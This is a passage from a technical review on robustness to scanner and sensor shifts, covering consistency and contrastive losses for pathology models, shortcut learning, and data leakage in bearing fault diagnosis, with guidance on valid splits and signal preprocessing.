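L = L_task(F(x), y) + λ L_cons(F(x), F(x′))

Here x and x′ show the same object, and L_cons penalises the network F for giving them different outputs. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty. A network can make L_cons zero by giving every input the same output, so setting λ too high harms performance on the task.

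Ryu and colleagues' method, SimCons, trains without real pairs by changing the colours and contrast of x to make x′. The team used the five-scanner slides only for testing. One way of altering the images raised the Dice score for the worst pair of scanners from 75.6 to 82.0, and adding the consistency loss raised it to 85.4. Accuracy on the outlining task rose from 80.0 to 82.1. In a separate test, task performance improved as λ increased to 0.3 and then declined.

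A contrastive loss avoids identical answers by pushing different objects apart as well as pulling matched recordings together. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, built one called ScanGen. For specimens m and n and scanners 1 and 2, it is

L = (1 − α) d(m₁, m₂)² + α max(0, r − d(m₁, n₁))²

where d is the distance between two sets of features. The first term pulls together two scans of one specimen. The second pushes apart two specimens from one scanner until they are a distance r from each other, and α balances the terms. The loss trains a small network between the frozen pretrained model and the classifier.

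The team used 323 lung cancer specimens, each scanned on six devices, to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene. They trained ScanGen on 54 specimens and tested it on 224 others. They measured inconsistency with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a specimen's raw scores across scanners divided by the absolute value of their mean. They then averaged this over specimens.

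| Pretrained model | Variation without ScanGen | Variation with ScanGen | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

Consistency improved for every model, by 8 to 69%. The measure divides by the mean raw score, which is near zero when the predicted probability is near 50%, so it exaggerates small disagreements there. The gains in AUROC are small for a test of 224 specimens, although AUROC rose in all five cases. Training on three types of scanner instead of six still improved consistency by 27%. Two similar Leica scanners appeared together in the worst combinations more often than any other pair, so the variety of devices matters as well as their number.

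Henriksen and colleagues applied one loss to the features inside the classifier and another to its final prediction. They trained on pairs from two scanners and tested on those and others. Agreement on survival rose above 95% for six of the eight pretrained models. In a second task, predicting whether a small bowel tumour had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement with Virchow2 rose from 83% to 97% and AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. The pretrained models stayed frozen, so their features still contained as much information about the scanner as before, but the classifiers learned to use it less. The best weight for the added losses ranged from 7.5 to 150 across models and tasks, so a user needs separate data to choose it.

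SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), changes the pretrained model itself and needs no medical labels. It uses a public dataset called PLISM, which combines 13 staining protocols with seven scanners. Each training step takes 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. For location i, the loss is in essence

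−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)/τ) ]

where z and z′ are features under the two combinations, sim is their cosine similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates. The loss is small when the matching tile is the most similar of the 900 candidates. All the candidates come from one scanner and stain, so recognising the scanner does not help to find the match. Training adjusts small added sets of weights, amounting to less than 5% of the model.

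On scanners not used in training, the share of tiles matched correctly among 256 candidates rose from 75.2–97.8% to at least 99.1% for all seven models. The tissue locations were the same as in training, so this does not test new tissue. The robustness index also rose for every model, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2, but the developers had used that index to decide when to stop training. Better evidence comes from 38 separate classification tasks, on which average AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.038.

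However, calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) worsened for four of the seven models. On one collection of cancer images, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The experiments cannot show whether the models stopped using hospital signatures that had inflated their scores or lost useful information about the tissue. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar gain for ten models, from an average index of 0.72 to 0.87, with no trade-off. But the SPECTRA paper notes that this preprint did not disclose its training objective or data, so other teams cannot check the procedure.

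### Pairing sensors on a machine

PLISM also contains matching images from six smartphone cameras, but SPECTRA's developers did not use them. For vibration, Wheat and colleagues came close to a paired test with their two accelerometers, but they never tried a classifier trained on one sensor on signals from the other.

Such a test needs more care than rescanning a slide. A damaged bearing keeps wearing, so the sensors should record at the same time. They cannot occupy exactly the same spot, so the engineer should also swap them between runs to separate the effect of the sensor from that of its position. Where noise is small, dividing the two spectra cancels the source:

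X₂(f) / X₁(f) ≈ H₂(f) / H₁(f)

The ratio shows how the second sensor and its mounting change each frequency that the machine excites. These recordings could come from a healthy machine, but they would then contain little information about frequencies that only a fault excites. The gains from slide scanners don't indicate how well consistency training would work here, because a poor mounting can completely remove a fault's high-frequency ringing.

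## Learning the machine instead of the fault

A bearing's signature can mislead a fault classifier, just as a hospital's signature can mislead a pathology classifier. *Challenges in the Practical Application of Data-Driven Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, a McMaster University thesis, reports that individual ball bearings have unique signatures. In many collections each bearing has only one label, so its signature is enough to predict that label. Every Paderborn recording of bearing K001 is healthy, and every recording of KA04 has outer-ring damage. A network that recognises KA04 by a quirk of its manufacture or its fit in the housing can label all of its recordings correctly without learning anything about damage.

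Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of one problem, which they call shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but not in the intended use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite an example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a network for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn the easier features when those are enough to classify the training examples.

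This shortcut is easier to learn when the training set has few bearings. If each bearing has only one label, a network can reach zero training error by recognizing each bearing and memorizing its label. With 11 bearings it has only 11 labels to memorize, but with thousands, a general sign of damage would probably be easier to learn.

### Equal scores, different cues

Suppose each recording has two cues, u for the fault and v for the bearing's signature. In the source data both equal +1 for a damaged bearing and −1 for a healthy one. A classifier reports damage when

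αu + (1 − α)v > 0

Every α from 0 to 1 gives zero error on the source data, including a held-out test set from the same bearings. Now suppose v is +1 or −1 at random on new bearings. The error is still zero if α is above one half, but 50% if α is below it. Because every α fits the training data and the source test equally well, the value that training produces depends on accidents such as the random starting weights.

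D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with about the same source error. These models may behave very differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

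D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, again varying only the seed. This experiment is closer to a change of sensor because the networks were also tested on a camera type absent from training. AUROC varied more between networks on that camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference remained in a statistical test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had similar calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

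Bearing studies rarely report such comparisons. In *When Labels Are Scarce*, a small network trained on about one second of signal per class averaged a macro-F1 of 0.65 on new Ottawa bearings over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.16 and one seed reaching 0.81. The paper gives no source scores for these runs, so they show that performance on new bearings varied between seeds, but not that the networks had scored equally well on the source data.

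Underspecification is the milder case, because a network that uses the fault cue does as well on the source data as one that uses the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish it from a structural conflict, in which the shortcut predicts better on the source data. Such a conflict arises when the fault is faint and the bearing's own signature is clear.

### A toy model with 48 bearings

Vieira and colleagues built an artificial dataset with exactly this conflict. It has 24 healthy and 24 faulty bearings, with 40 samples from each. A sample consists of 51 numbers, all with random noise of standard deviation 1:

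- Three fault features average 1.5 on faulty bearings and 0 on healthy ones.
- Each bearing also has an identity feature of its own, which averages 8 in samples from that bearing and 0 in samples from the other 47.

The identity features of new bearings contain no information about their health, so the best possible classifier for new bearings uses only the fault features. Call these F₁, F₂ and F₃, and write a for 1.5. Healthy and faulty samples are equally common, so the best rule picks the state under which the observed values are more likely. For normally distributed noise, the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is

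Σ [Fᵢ² − (Fᵢ − a)²] / 2 = a(F₁ + F₂ + F₃) − 3a²/2

This is positive when the mean of the three features is above a/2, or 0.75. The mean has a standard deviation of 1/√3, and the threshold lies a/2 from the average of either group. The share of correct answers is therefore

Φ( (a/2) / (1/√3) ) = Φ(a√3/2) = Φ(1.299) = 0.903

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Nobody can expect more than 90.3% on new bearings, however good the classifier.

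The ceiling does not apply to bearings from the training set. An identity feature of 8 is so far above the noise that a threshold at 4 misclassifies it about three times in 100,000. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, can give positive weights to the identity features of faulty training bearings and negative weights to those of healthy ones. In the tests by Vieira and colleagues, it scored above 90.3% on new samples from training bearings.

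A simplified calculation shows how the number of training bearings matters. Take B training bearings, half of them faulty, and a linear classifier that gives all their identity features weights of equal size. If the balance between fault and identity features is the best one for the training bearings, accuracy is

Φ( √(1.69 + 64/B) ) on known bearings, and Φ( 1.69 / √(1.69 + 64/B) ) on new ones.

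| Training bearings B | Known bearings | New bearings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 16 | 99.1% | 76% |
| 32 | 97.3% | 81% |

The term 64/B is the shortcut's contribution. It shrinks as B grows because the classifier must add up all B identity features to use them, and each adds its own noise. On new bearings, these features contribute only noise. These figures come from the formula, but Vieira and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. With more training bearings, accuracy on new bearings rose and the benefit of testing on known ones shrank.

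The team also trained a decision tree with a maximum depth of three. It applies at most three thresholds to any sample, so it can single out only a few bearings and must classify the rest by their fault features. Logistic regression did better on known bearings, but the tree was more accurate on new ones whenever there were four or more training bearings. In those cases, an engineer who relied on the test on known bearings would have chosen the worse model for new ones.

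The tree did well because its depth was limited. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effects of several kinds of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets. When the training data contained copies of test rows, the leakage affected decision trees without a depth limit more than the other five algorithms compared.

### One trained network, several test sets

Data leakage occurs when training and test data share information that will be missing in real use. A bearing's signature is leaked if the same bearing appears in both sets but the model will later be used on other bearings. Many teams had already seen scores fall after they used different bearings for training and testing. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues, 2024) tested six diagnosis methods on two datasets, with three ways of splitting the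 data, and found that accuracy fell by over 40% depending on the split.

In this kind of comparison, the score could fall because reserving bearings for testing leaves fewer for the network to learn from. Vieira and colleagues ruled out this explanation by training a network once and changing only the test set.

For Paderborn, they used the six healthy bearings and 11 with natural damage to either the inner or the outer ring, and drew 20 different splits. The network trained on three of the four operating conditions, 15 of the 20 repeated measurements, and the first three quarters of each recording from the training bearings. They used the data held back from these bearings to test the network on known bearings. The network, a CNN with long filters in its first layer, gave a separate yes-or-no score for each fault type. The table shows the average AUROC over fault types, with the standard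 deviation over splits or training groups, for networks given the raw waveform.

| Test recordings | Paderborn | CWRU | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 0.54 ± 0.18 | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Known bearings, new condition or severity | 0.87 ± 0.15 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.90 ± 0.04 |
| Known bearings, repeated measurement | 0.99 ± 0.02 | | |
| Later part of the training recordings | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

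On the Paderborn dataset, the same network was close to perfect on repeated measurements and close to chance on new bearings. Its score fell by 0.12 under a new operating condition and by 0.44 on new bearings. The gap between these two tests was smaller with the envelope spectrum as input, when the network scored 0.88 in a new condition and 0.77 on new bearings. Vieira and colleagues report very small p-values for these differences, but all 20 splits draw on the same 17 bearings, so they are not 20 independent trials. The differences are still large enough to be convincing.

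The CWRU result is the most extreme. Each network was trained on three recordings, one per fault type, all with the same load and pit size. It ranked the faults perfectly when the same bearings ran at other loads, but scored 0.63 on bearings with other pit sizes. This test left out healthy bearings because CWRU has too few to separate them properly.

To see what one of these networks had learned, the team picked out the 15 internal features with the largest weights for each fault type. Recordings of one bearing at four loads produced nearly the same pattern in these features, but other bearings with the same inner- or outer-ring fault often produced a different one. This is consistent with the network having memorised individual bearings. However, each CWRU bearing also has its own pit, so the network may have learned the details of that pit instead, which would be of equally little use on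 another bearing.

Known bearings changed the Ottawa score by only 0.03, probably for two reasons. First, the team diluted the test by replacing only the recordings of severe damage, about a third of the collection, with ones from training bearings. Second, the collection has recordings of every bearing both before and after it was damaged, so a bearing's signature does not reveal whether it is healthy, though it does reveal which type of fault it will develop.

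### How many published results are affected

Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested on a single dataset. They drew ten at random from suitable papers in *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, a leading journal in the field, and added eight from elsewhere. One paper did not describe how it split its data. Of the other 17, eight split it at random and nine by condition, usually load, and none used separate bearings for training and testing. All 17 reported scores above 97%, and five reported 100%.

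Eighteen papers are a small sample, but older audits found similar problems. One audit of papers from 2008 to 2020 found that 40 of the 41 using CWRU had a design open to this bias. Wheat and colleagues examined 55 papers on the Paderborn data and found that only six dealt with the problem properly. They classed ten as likely to be affected, so their audit does not show that the other 49 are all wrong. Vieira and colleagues cite these audits as evidence that over 90% of papers have splitting problems, but the Paderborn count does not support a figure that high.

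Leakage may also have distorted the choice between kinds of model. Networks with many weights can memorise more bearings, so a leaky test favours them. When Vieira and colleagues used different bearings for training and testing, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with hand-computed features scored higher than their best network on CWRU (0.85 to 0.75) and on a dataset from Hanoi (0.81 to 0.77). The network did better on Paderborn and Ottawa. The team suspects that part of deep learning's reported lead comes from faulty splits. This is plausible, but establishing it would require reanalysing the original studies.

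### More bearings or more recordings

If the shortcut weakens as bearings are added, a dataset's value should depend more on its number of bearings than on its hours of signal. Vieira and colleagues tested this on the Ottawa dataset by training networks with one, two, three or four bearings per fault type. More bearings also mean more data, so they adjusted the number of passes through the training set to give each network the same total amount of training. With three bearings per fault type, training made 600 passes through 36 recordings, and with two it made 900 passes through 24. Average AUROC still rose with the number of bearings, and the trend was the same on Paderborn, CWRU and the Hanoi data.

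Equal exposure does not fully settle the matter, because with one bearing per fault type the network goes through the same 12 recordings 1,800 times, and that much repetition may itself encourage memorisation. The team varied the starting point and strength of each training excerpt, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A comparison between the datasets suggests that performance on new bearings depends on more than the number of bearings in training. In the team's main tests, the Paderborn networks trained on 880 recordings from 11 bearings and reached an AUROC of 0.55 on new bearings with raw waveforms. The Ottawa networks trained on 36 recordings from 12 bearings and reached 0.91. The datasets differ in many ways, including how the damage arose, but only the Ottawa networks saw each training bearing in three states of health, so they could not use a bearing's identity as a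 shortcut to its health. An engineer who builds a new dataset might therefore gain more from recording each bearing before and after damage than from repeating measurements in one state.

For gearboxes, too, variety in the training data mattered more than length. In *When Labels Are Scarce*, macro-F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.51 when the training data grew from one recording per class to six, with four windows from each. Taking twice as many windows from the same six recordings added little. However, with a fixed total of 12 windows per class, three recordings with four windows each did better than six with two, so the network also needed enough signal from each recording.

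### When a test on known bearings is fair

Models sometimes score well even when the training and test bearings are separate. Nagaswetha and Pathak's network, for example, reached its 0.95 on Paderborn bearings absent from training, after a change of torque. Two other Paderborn studies that appear to have kept the bearings separate also report strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce the results of these two studies or the 98.3% of the original Paderborn paper, although all three papers describe their splits clearly.

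The choice of bearings may explain some of the disagreement. Across 100 ways of dividing the Paderborn bearings into training and test sets, the standard deviation of AUROC was between 0.13 and 0.20, depending on the input. A team that tested on easy bearings could therefore score much higher than one that tested on hard bearings, even if both reported their results honestly.

Whether a test should include bearings the model was trained on depends on what the model is for. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a widely used archive of 128 time-series datasets. In one dataset, the classifier must identify which of 52 pigs produced a recording of airway pressure. A test for that task must contain new recordings of the same pigs, whereas a test of gesture recognition for new users must contain people absent from the training data. By these standards,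 41 of the 128 datasets have leakage, 17 of them because identical series occur in both training and test data. For another 65, the records are too incomplete to tell.

By the same reasoning, a condition-wise split is fair for a model that will serve only the machines it was trained on. If a company monitors 20 motors and never uses the model elsewhere, the model can legitimately rely on those motors' signatures because they will still be present in use. But the usual condition-wise split also assumes that the bearing damage will be the same as in training. On a real motor, staff would replace a damaged bearing, and the new one would have its own signature. Only the housing, mounting and sensor would stay the same.

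A more realistic test for a known machine would be to train the network on a bearing's healthy recordings and test it on the same bearing after it becomes damaged. Vieira and colleagues do not count this as leakage. It is a harder test, because a network that relied on the bearing's signature would label the damaged bearing healthy.

Condition-wise tests can also be hard when the condition changes a lot. Silva (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Generalize Across Load?*, diagnosed broken rotor bars from a motor's current and kept each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set. Nearly every method scored perfectly at loads it had trained on. When trained only on high loads and tested on low ones, every method failed, scoring 0.22 to 0.40 on a dataset with five severity levels.

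*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) shows how much the dataset matters. Its combination of classifiers was 100% accurate at a new load on CWRU, but only 25 to 41% accurate at new speeds on another dataset, JNU. Even 41% was no better than always giving the most common answer. Reuse of the same damaged bearings could still explain the perfect CWRU score, but a difference in sampling rate could not, because the healthy and faulty recordings had the same effective rate.

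### Rules for a valid split

1. Hold out whatever will be new in use. If staff replace bearings, keep all recordings of a bearing on one side. If the model will go to new machines, hold out whole machines. Factory records often identify only the sensor, and Vieira and colleagues then suggest holding out sensors, preferably in groups of neighbours, because a sensor also picks up vibration from nearby bearings.

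2. Split first, and only then cut windows, add altered copies or select features. Scaling the data with averages from the whole dataset is also wrong in principle, but Roth found that mistakes of this kind changed AUROC by no more than 0.005 on tabular data. An engineer short of time should check the bearings first.

3. Separate the healthy bearings too. CWRU has one healthy pair, and several studies that carefully separated its faulty bearings used this pair in both training and testing. Vieira and colleagues trained on healthy signals from one end of the motor and tested on those from the other, then swapped the ends.

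4. Use other bearings to choose the settings. In Roth's experiments, choosing among models by their test score raised the reported AUROC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten seeds raised it by 0.045. The effect of seeds disappeared at about 5,000 examples, but a bearing dataset has only a few dozen independent ones. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) shows that the rule is workable even with 15 Paderborn bearings. In each of its five rounds, three bearings per class serve for training, one for development and one for testing.

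5. Repeat the test with different bearings held out, not only with different random seeds, and report the spread.

6. Look for cues that all bearings of a class share. Vieira and colleagues give the example of interference that is present in all the faulty recordings and missing from the healthy ones. A network can use it on new bearings as easily as on those it trained on. No way of dividing the bearings removes such a cue, so the engineer has to check how the recordings were made or test on data from another rig.

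## Removing known differences before training

Holding out whole bearings for testing gives a realistic score but doesn't raise it. Engineers can raise it by removing known differences, such as those in sampling rate, shaft speed and bearing geometry, before the network receives the signals. Each correction also discards information, some of which might have helped identify the fault.

| Correction | What it removes | What it needs | What it discards |
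|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to a common rate | Differences between data loggers | Both sampling rates | Everything above half the lower rate |
| Envelope analysis | The frequency at which a particular housing rings | A frequency band that contains the ringing | That frequency, and all vibration outside the band |
| Order tracking | The movement of fault peaks with speed | Shaft speed, to within about 1% | Frequencies in hertz, so fixed resonances appear to move |
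| Multiples of the fault frequency | Differences in speed and bearing geometry | Shaft speed and geometry | Peaks that belong to no expected fault |
| Scaling by a healthy baseline | Constant effects of housing, mounting and sensor | Healthy recordings from the target machine | The absolute vibration level, and any damage already present |

### A common sampling rate

Software reduces a 48 kHz recording to 12 kHz by filtering out frequencies above 6 kHz and then keeping every fourth sample. Without the filter, a 10 kHz vibration would appear at 2 kHz in the new recording. Vieira and colleagues resampled the CWRU recordings to 12 kHz and the Paderborn and Hanoi recordings to 42 kHz.

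If the target machine has the slower data logger, the engineer should reduce the training recordings to that logger's rate and train on those, because raising the target recordings to the faster rate adds samples but no information. The training and target windows must also cover the same length of time.

### Envelope analysis

Suppose each shock makes the housing ring at 3 kHz. Near that frequency the signal is roughly

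x(t) = a(t) cos(2π · 3000t)

where a(t) jumps at each shock and then dies away. Software filters the signal to a band around the ringing and computes a copy x̂(t) in which every frequency component lags by a quarter of a cycle. This step is the Hilbert transform. The copy is about a(t) sin(2π · 3000t), so

√(x(t)² + x̂(t)²) = a(t)

and the 3 kHz drops out. A housing that rings at 4 kHz gives a similar envelope, provided the band includes both frequencies. The spectrum of a(t) has peaks at the shock rate and its multiples. How quickly the ringing dies away also depends on the housing, and the envelope keeps that difference.

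The method doesn't need the speed or geometry, but someone has to choose the frequency band. For Paderborn, Vieira and colleagues used 500 Hz to 10 kHz, much wider than the 2 to 6 kHz of Nagaswetha and Pathak. A wide band is more likely to include the ringing of an unfamiliar housing, but it also lets in more noise. Both bands exclude the low frequencies at which an unbalanced or misaligned shaft vibrates, so a network given only the envelope is poorly suited to those faults.

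### Order tracking

The peaks in the envelope spectrum still move with speed. Order tracking replaces time with shaft angle: software works out how far the shaft has turned at each moment, then interpolates the signal at equal steps of angle. Frequencies become orders, or cycles per turn of the shaft:

order = f / f_r

An outer-ring pit in the Paderborn bearing produces 3.05 shocks per turn at both 1,500 and 900 rpm.

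Resonances stay at a fixed frequency in hertz, so order tracking a raw waveform would hold the fault peaks still but move the resonances. For example, a 3 kHz resonance lies at 120 orders at 1,500 rpm and at 200 orders at 900 rpm. Nagaswetha and Pathak avoided this shift by computing the envelope before order tracking. They then took windows of 15 turns, with 128 points per turn.

When the speed fell to 900 rpm, order tracking raised the Fourier neural operator's accuracy on new bearings from 36% to 61%. The network recognised 74% of windows with outer-ring damage, up from 3%, and 84% of those with inner-ring damage, up from 4%. But it recognised only 24% of healthy windows, down from 100%, so about three in four would have raised false alarms. Order tracking had put the peaks in the right place, but the network's division between healthy and damaged signals still shifted with speed.

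The CNN improved only from 0.38 to 0.43, and none of the 27 configurations that Nagaswetha and Pathak tried exceeded 0.44. When torque or radial force changed but speed did not, order tracking changed the operator's accuracy by no more than 0.01.

Nagaswetha and Pathak cut each window to exactly 15 turns without resampling it, a simpler procedure that worked equally well for the operator. Accuracy was 0.63, compared with only 0.37 for windows of 0.6 seconds at both speeds. Bin k of a spectrum represents k cycles per window, so in a 15-turn window an order of 3.05 falls near bin 46 at any speed.

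Both procedures need an accurate speed. A 1% error in the fault orders reduced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.51, and a 2% error reduced it to 0.35, which removed the whole gain. In a 15-turn window, a 2% error moves the outer-ring peak by about one bin. A motor's nameplate speed may therefore not be accurate enough, since the CWRU motor slows by 3.7% between no load and 3 horsepower.

Even that small change affected the operator. After training on the two larger CWRU pit sizes at the lightest load, it scored 0.52 on the smallest pits at other loads. Order tracking raised the score to 0.91, while the CNN scored 1.00 without order tracking. However, correcting for speed does not help with an unfamiliar shape of damage. No network trained on the other two sizes recognised the 0.014-inch outer-ring pit, even when the training data came from the target load.

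### Multiples of the fault frequency

A fault's order still depends on the bearing's geometry. An outer-ring pit appears at 3.05 orders in the Paderborn bearing and at 3.585 in the CWRU one. Dividing each frequency by the expected fault frequency instead of the shaft speed puts the peaks at 1, 2, 3 and so on for both bearings. Each fault type needs its own axis, because inner-ring and outer-ring faults have different expected frequencies.

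Measuring the envelope spectrum only where peaks should occur is often simpler. Vieira and colleagues recorded its height at the first five multiples of each fault frequency. They added five measures of the waveform's strength and shape, including kurtosis, and gave all these features to two classical classifiers, a random forest and a support vector machine. Measuring the spectrum only at chosen multiples leaves out everything between them, including the sidebands of inner-ring damage and any fault the engineer did not anticipate.

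Slip can shift the real peak slightly from its calculated position. Software can search a band around each expected value, but even narrow bands can overlap. In the Paderborn bearing, the fifth multiple of the outer-ring frequency is only 3% above the third multiple of the inner-ring frequency, so bands extending 2% to either side would overlap.

### The machine's own healthy baseline

None of these steps removes the full effect of the housing, mounting and sensor. If the target machine has supplied healthy recordings, an engineer can express each feature v relative to them:

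z = (v − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation while the machine was healthy. For a whole spectrum, the equivalent is a ratio:

|X_now(f)| / |X_healthy(f)| ≈ |S_now(f)| / |S_healthy(f)|

The transfer path H cancels as long as noise is small and nobody has moved the sensor. Speed and load must also match, or the ratio will include their effects. If the machine was already worn when the baseline began, the correction treats that wear as normal.

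A new speed has no baseline yet. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) assumes that a machine classified as healthy just before a change of condition is still healthy just after it. On that assumption, an engineer could use the first recordings at the new speed as the baseline for that speed. But any damage too faint to detect at the old speed would then become part of the new baseline.

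Scaling each window by its own mean and standard deviation, unlike scaling by a baseline, needs no healthy period, but it also removes any rise in vibration that a fault causes. Vieira and colleagues included per-window scaling as an option when tuning their network on four datasets with three inputs each, and the tuning selected it in none of the 12 cases. Each test used only one rig, where absolute levels are comparable, so per-window scaling may still be useful between machines. They did not test scaling by a healthy baseline.

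Another option is to estimate the transfer path and divide it out, which Matania, Klein and Bortman (2022) argue is important for transfer between machines. Earlier methods estimated only how much the path amplifies each frequency, and not the phase (the delay of each component), which also affects the shape of the waveform. Their method estimates both for gear signals. *Transfer learning for fault classification in heavy rotating machines* uses an estimated transfer path to move a classifier between sensors with little or no fault data, in a case of gear wear. Neither study shows that the approach works for bearings.

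### Which inputs worked on new bearings

Vieira and colleagues compared several inputs on bearings that were not in the training data. The Hanoi collection they used has 33 bearings, 28 with artificial faults. The table gives the average AUROC and its standard deviation over 100 splits.

| Model and input | Paderborn | CWRU | Ottawa | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, waveform | 0.55 ± 0.20 | 0.63 ± 0.10 | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.05 |
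| CNN, spectrum | 0.64 ± 0.16 | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.69 ± 0.07 |
| CNN, envelope spectrum | 0.80 ± 0.13 | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| Random forest, hand-made features | 0.70 ± 0.16 | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

On the Paderborn dataset, envelope analysis raised the same kind of network's score from near chance to 0.80. It helped less on CWRU, where the random forest did best. On Ottawa, the plain spectrum worked best and the hand-made features worked worst.

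The variety of the training data may explain this pattern. The networks trained on 7 distinct cases of damage for Paderborn, 12 for CWRU and 24 for Ottawa. With few cases, a network can't easily learn which parts of a signal to ignore, and envelope analysis removes some of those parts in advance. With more cases, it can find useful features that the engineer's preprocessing would have discarded. The Hanoi results fit this explanation only partly, because the random forest did best there but the CNN did better on waveforms than on envelopes.

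The Ottawa results may also overstate how well the plain spectrum works, because Vieira and colleagues chose their CNN from five designs by testing them on that dataset with waveforms and spectra, but not envelopes. In any case, the plain spectrum's lead of 0.03 over the envelope spectrum is smaller than the variation between splits.

Prior knowledge did not make up for having very few bearings to train on. In the team's separate CWRU experiment, with one bearing per fault type in training and no tuning, the waveform scored 0.63 and the other two inputs 0.64. Leaky tests, which reuse bearings from training, also hide the benefit of a better input such as envelopes. In the controlled Paderborn experiment, all three inputs were almost perfect on repeated measurements of known bearings, and clear differences appeared only on new bearings.

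Even the 0.80 on Paderborn would be hard to use in a factory. With thresholds set to catch 90% of faults, the inner-ring detector raised false alarms on 24% of recordings without that fault, and the outer-ring detector on 60%.

Other work suggests that physical knowledge improves predictions. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed 212 studies and found consistent gains over conventional baselines. But most solutions were specific to one problem, and researchers rarely publish methods that fail to beat a baseline. Braun et al. call for benchmarks that compare different ways of including physics, which would be more useful to an engineer than another comparison with a network that uses none.

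### Classifying faults without faulty recordings

Zero-fault-shot learning aims to classify faults on a machine without any examples of those faults from that machine. Bechhoefer, Matania and Bortman (2023) note in *A Hypothesis testing approach to Zero-Fault-Shot learning for Damage Component Classification* that this situation is common because most monitored machines have only healthy data.

*Zero-fault-shot learning for bearing spall type classification by hybrid approach* (2025) goes furthest in correcting the input. Physics-based algorithms turn each signal into features meant to stay the same across machines, and a fully connected network then classifies the type of spall, a pit left by flaking metal. Accuracy was at least 98% on each of six datasets, compared with at most 60% for the previous best algorithm. The paper's keywords include "simulation to reality", which suggests that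 training used simulated faults in place of real ones.

If no real faults entered training, the network cannot have memorised the damaged test bearings, which makes this result more credible than most scores of 98%. The developers could still have tuned the physics-based steps to these well-known datasets. The task was also only to identify the type of damage, so the result does not show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a healthy bearing.

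### Giving the network the speed

An engineer can also supply the speed as an extra input instead of removing its effect. The network then estimates p(y | x, c), where c is the operating condition. This can help it interpret a peak near 75 Hz, whose meaning depends on the speed. But a network trained only at 1,500 rpm receives the same c every time, so it can't learn how to respond to another value. Order tracking doesn't need examples at the new speed, because the same formula converts hertz to orders at every speed.

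There is little direct evidence on whether the extra input helps. Han and colleagues left speed and load out of their gearbox network's input because factories often lack those measurements. When they plotted the raw signals in two dimensions, the signals grouped by speed but not by torque. A network can therefore infer something about speed from vibration alone, which may reduce the benefit of supplying speed as an input.

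The closest test is in *Graph Neural Networks for Virtual Sensing in Complex Systems* (2024), which predicts the load on a bearing instead of its faults. Adjusting a CNN's features according to rotational speed improved the predictions somewhat, but not under all conditions.

A network that is given the operating condition as an input can also use it as a shortcut. If the training data contained one type of fault only at low loads, the network could identify that fault from the load alone. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) uses the condition only as a training target. One part of the model learns to predict the condition from the features, while the part that produces the features learns to make this prediction fail. According to the paper, this can distort information about the fault, because the signs of a fault and of the operating condition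 are intertwined.

### Changing speed, unknown bearings and combined faults

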